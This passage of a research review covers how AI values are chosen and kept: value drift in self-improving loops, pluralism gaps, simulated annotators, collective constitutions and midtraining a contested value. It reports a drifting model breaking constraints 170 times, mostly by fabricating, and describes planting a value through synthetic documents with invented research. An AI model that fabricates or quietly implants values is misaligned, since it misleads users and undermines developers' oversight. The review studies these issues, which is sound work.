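In tests on 189 tasks, code scores rose from 0.67 to 0.80 and average drift stayed below the limit. Truthfulness scores rose only from 0.68 to 0.70, and the model broke constraints 170 times on those tasks, most often by making things up.

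This is limited evidence for a safeguard against value drift. The "improved" model in each cycle is the same model with a new prompt, so the experiment didn't test the effect of changing its weights. Sahoo and colleagues expected an unmonitored loop to drift more but reported no results for one. The index can also miss important changes. Changing one date in a biography from true to false would barely move it, while turning a correct paragraph into a list could move it considerably. And because the index measures distance from the original model, it can't detect a fault that model already had.

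Extra safety training does not always fully repair a model that has drifted. It raised one self-play model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. Shao and colleagues recommend that developers record every change and save versions that have passed safety tests, so they can return to one of them. This works only if the tests were good enough to show which versions were safe.

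## Whose values does model-generated data carry?

Preventing drift preserves a model's values, whoever chose them. Better labelling can help a model apply a stated value, such as respect for the user's beliefs, but it doesn't settle who decides which values to state. If a constitution favours secular advice, a more accurate AI judge will enforce that preference more reliably, which doesn't help a user who wanted religious advice. If the constitution leaves the value unstated, the choice depends on the AI judge instead.

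### Answers that nobody gets to choose

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts and prepared answers that expressed opposing values. Most prompts covered two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression.

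Each person saw 20 prompts and picked one of four answers to each: one from each end of a dimension, a balanced one, and an unedited answer from a Llama model. A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or security-minded one 0. The models wrote their own answers to the same prompts, and GPT-4o classified them. On answers the researchers had labelled, GPT-4o matched their labels 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension.

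People's average scores centred near the middle and spread widely in every country. The models' answers in English fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, and 59% of people were more traditional or more concerned with security than any of the 21 models. That figure is uncertain because each person's score rests on only about seven choices per dimension, but chance can't explain why the models' scores aren't centred near the middle like people's. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some leaned the other way in Hindi.

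This affects training because preference labels only compare the answers on offer. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to a prompt, the usual maximum for collecting labels, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer on average. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. If a religious user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and gets four secular condolences, the user can only record which is least unsatisfying, and so could an AI judge that understood the user perfectly.

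To test how much this matters, the researchers had GPT-4o label answers according to one chosen value at a time and trained Llama models on the labels. With ordinary answers, fine-tuning hardly moved the models towards the chosen value, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70–90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results, these win rates measure what the models could learn from its labels, not what people would think of the models. They do suggest that a model still holds views that its default answers leave out, which fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's range without erasing it.

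### Asking a model to stand in for a group

A cheaper method is to tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Black woman in her fifties, and use its answers in place of a real person's. Early results conflicted. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Argyle and colleagues found in 2023 that the answers of models given a social background correlated with those of the matching group. Santurkar and colleagues found large mismatches in the same year, even when they steered a model towards a group.

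Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models on texts that people had rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. They compared the spread of ratings, not only the average:

similarity = 1 − (average number of steps the model's ratings must move to match the group's) / 4

The score compares the model's ratings with a group's on a five-point scale, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means they are at opposite ends. In one example, four men and four women rated a crude comment about laws on women's bodies. Both groups had the same average, but the men stayed near the middle, while two women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. A large Llama model scored 0.91 when told to answer as a man. When told to answer as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and scored 0.67. Its published probabilities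 without either instruction give scores of 0.76 for the men and 0.64 for the women, so the instructions helped mainly with the men.

Across the full data, models given no profile came closest to White and college-educated raters. For models without chat training, the average gap in closeness between White and Black raters was 0.089, as if more than a third of the ratings had been moved one step further from Black raters' views. The gap was about half as large after chat training. But adding a profile to chat-trained models tended to move them towards majority groups and away from minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also found that this kind of prompting was unreliable and failed for the groups it was supposed to represent.

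Checking the model against human annotators may not reveal the problem. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator without reducing agreement in the annotator pool. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, models that followed the larger group often passed, even when they were somewhat noisier than the human annotators. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool, even if it was less noisy than the humans.

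*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of simulated annotators. It asked models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, instead of asking them to pose as a member of the group. One estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. It was also more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group.

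A model can estimate a group's views more accurately than a handful of human labels and still be quite wrong. If 60% of women would call a comment toxic, one woman's yes or no has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 as an estimate of that share. Averaging five women's answers reduces the error to 0.048, the same as for a guess that is 22 percentage points off. The model is therefore useful when a developer would otherwise buy three labels per comment, but it doesn't replace a proper survey. Letting the model reason in writing could make it less accurate, apparently because it began applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting people's reactions. Amin and colleagues still recommend human labels for rare or very specific groups, and wherever people's participation matters in itself.

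### Matching the spread of opinion

Developers can also train a model to reproduce a population's disagreements. In one survey question, 54% of Americans called education spending a top priority, 34% important, 8% a lower priority, and 4% opposed an increase. Training on majority preferences would push a model towards the first answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, instead used the percentages themselves as the target:

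loss = −Σ (share of people giving the answer) × log(model's probability for it)

The loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to the share of the public that chose it. Training a small Llama model with this loss cut its average distance from public opinion from 0.22 to 0.13 on held-out questions. The effect carried over better to closely related topics, and a version trained on answers from a game show lost some of its creative ability. The method also depends on human survey data, so it extends human input but doesn't replace it. Matching the public's percentages is an odd goal for a chat assistant, because a user who asked about education spending would get one opinion drawn at random, when a summary of the disagreement would be more useful.

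Since human answers are expensive, developers also must choose whose to buy. The routing method by Ding and colleagues can favour people whose preferences the AI predicts badly. Under their main setting, an equally informative label counts about 2.5 times as much for someone with an accuracy score of 0.7 as for someone at 0.9. Developers can also give a chosen group extra weight. The researchers tested this by doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people and turning off the priority for those the AI predicts badly. That tenth received more than a third of the labels, and average accuracy across all the people fell.

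These priorities barely affected the trained model. Across four settings, each measure of how well it predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 percentage points. Picking informative labels had a larger effect, improving on random selection by at least 0.37 points. These tests used simulated people, so we don't yet know whether directing labels to neglected groups makes a model serve them better.

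### Letting the public write the principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct approach that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried in 2023. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the 1,127 proposals to 275.

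To choose among these statements, the researchers sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the score is 0.77. If 95% and 60% agree, it is 0.57. A cut-off of about 0.72 gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

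The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human labels for helpfulness. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other model on mathematics and helpfulness. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

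The model trained with the public constitution matched every political group's opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants may have wanted this, since they had asked for impartiality.

The organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, wrote 21 opening statements, and removed proposals that a constitution couldn't implement, such as having the AI report crimes. The rule for selecting statements probably mattered more than these choices. It favours statements that both groups accept, so the finished text gives the least guidance on questions that divide people, and the AI judge has to decide those.

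OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares an existing document, the Model Spec, which states how the company's models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt on a sensitive subject and explained their choices. Three of the answers were written to reflect different opinions, which partly avoids the problem of missing options. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

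Researchers and a model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the amendments reflected their views, and it reports changes to the document but not their effect on a trained model. The 80% figure also depends on how GPT-5 interpreted the rules, which OpenAI notes was probably influenced by earlier training on human preferences.

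Neither project gave the public a binding vote. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that companies have explored such methods without meaningfully adopting them, and sees little incentive for companies to give up control. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that Anthropic's experiment proved that public constitution-making is feasible, and suggests that public bodies could interpret the principles in particular cases.

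*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a way to handle the disagreements that a consensus rule leaves out, using Denmark as its example of a country building its own model. The constitution would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's wording with equal standing, much as courts publish dissenting opinions, and the record would show if the same group kept losing. For contested provisions, a developer could have the model present both positions or hand the question to a person.

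So far the evidence for this comes from a simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that people acting in good faith held 75% of the seats on the deciding committee. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and choosing a trustworthy committee is a large part of the problem.

### Teaching a contested value

The techniques for teaching widely shared values also work for disputed ones. People disagree about how much animals' interests should count, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught a small Llama model to give them more weight. They used fewer than 3,000 documents generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, many in the style of institutional reports. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions practise and that helpful, honest AI systems naturally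 develop, but contained no instruction to care about animals. The template for the documents credited research findings to institutions picked at random from a list, so the research was evidently invented. Anthropic's document pipeline forbids invented facts of this kind.

On 26 questions about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77%, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text, so the format may not explain the difference. A separate model trained on documents about animals showed more compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density.

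The scores may be inflated because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the tests. This combination is known to favour the student, an effect called preference leakage. The student trained on Gemini's documents scored 47%, compared with 38% for Claude's and 37% for Grok's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh attribute the difference to better data, but preference leakage could also explain it.

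The advantage didn't last through 5,000 examples of ordinary chat training, after which the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%. Later training may also remove a value that someone slips in early, but this isn't guaranteed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that others could use the same procedure to teach undesirable values, and they call for developers to disclose such training and involve outside groups in choosing the values.

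### Who should decide

The main argument for keeping people in charge of the principles is accountability. People have to live with the results, and they can object to a decision or replace whoever made it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a written constitution makes this easier because the public can read and debate it, unlike the private choices of thousands of crowdworkers. Asking a model to choose the principles also gives much of the decision to whoever chose its earlier training data, since its opinion about which values matter comes from that training.

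One fair objection is that most existing human feedback does not represent humanity. Anthropic's widely used public preference data contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English, by just 115 people. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset is broader, with 3,603 annotators and two-thirds of its data not in English, but it covers only five countries. This is a reason to choose a broader group of people. The tests of simulated annotators give little reason to think that a model would represent the missing groups more fairly.

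A harder objection is that people may have no shared view to represent. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries said they wanted from AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as following expert consensus, presenting all sides, or stating unpopular facts. Among people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it.

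*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found similar disagreement among 1,095 American and German raters. When several people rated the same answer on a five-point scale, their ratings differed in 85% of cases, counting differences of a single point. Men rated answers as less toxic than women did, and models trained separately on each sex's ratings differed by 3.4 percentage points in toxicity. Members of the same group often disagreed too, so giving each group a representative wouldn't account for all its members' views.

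Even when people disagree, some procedures for combining their judgments work better than others. In the same study, training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority verdict, which discards minority opinions. Letting users choose also resolves some disputes. Many participants in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. Other disputes, such as whether a model should help with political persuasion, affect people who never use it, so someone has to decide them for everyone.

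The remaining objection is that models may apply values more consistently than hurried raters, and often they do. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a model sort the responses by value, it agreed with a human coder about as well as a second person did. In the tests by Amin and colleagues, the models' estimates varied much less than people's. Consistency is useful in applying a principle, but it can't be used to choose one, because a judge that always puts free speech above protection from insult is as consistent as one that always does the opposite.

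When the public doesn't control a model's values, a company's staff usually does, rather than a model acting alone. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a short summary of its experiment, acknowledges that a small number of developers primarily set the values of today's models. Involving the public doesn't entirely remove that power, because somebody still has to choose the participants and the voting rule before anyone can vote. Beltoft and colleagues accept that no procedure can authorise its own creation. They ask the designers to say who gave them the job, whom they answer to, and whether the public's decisions will be binding.
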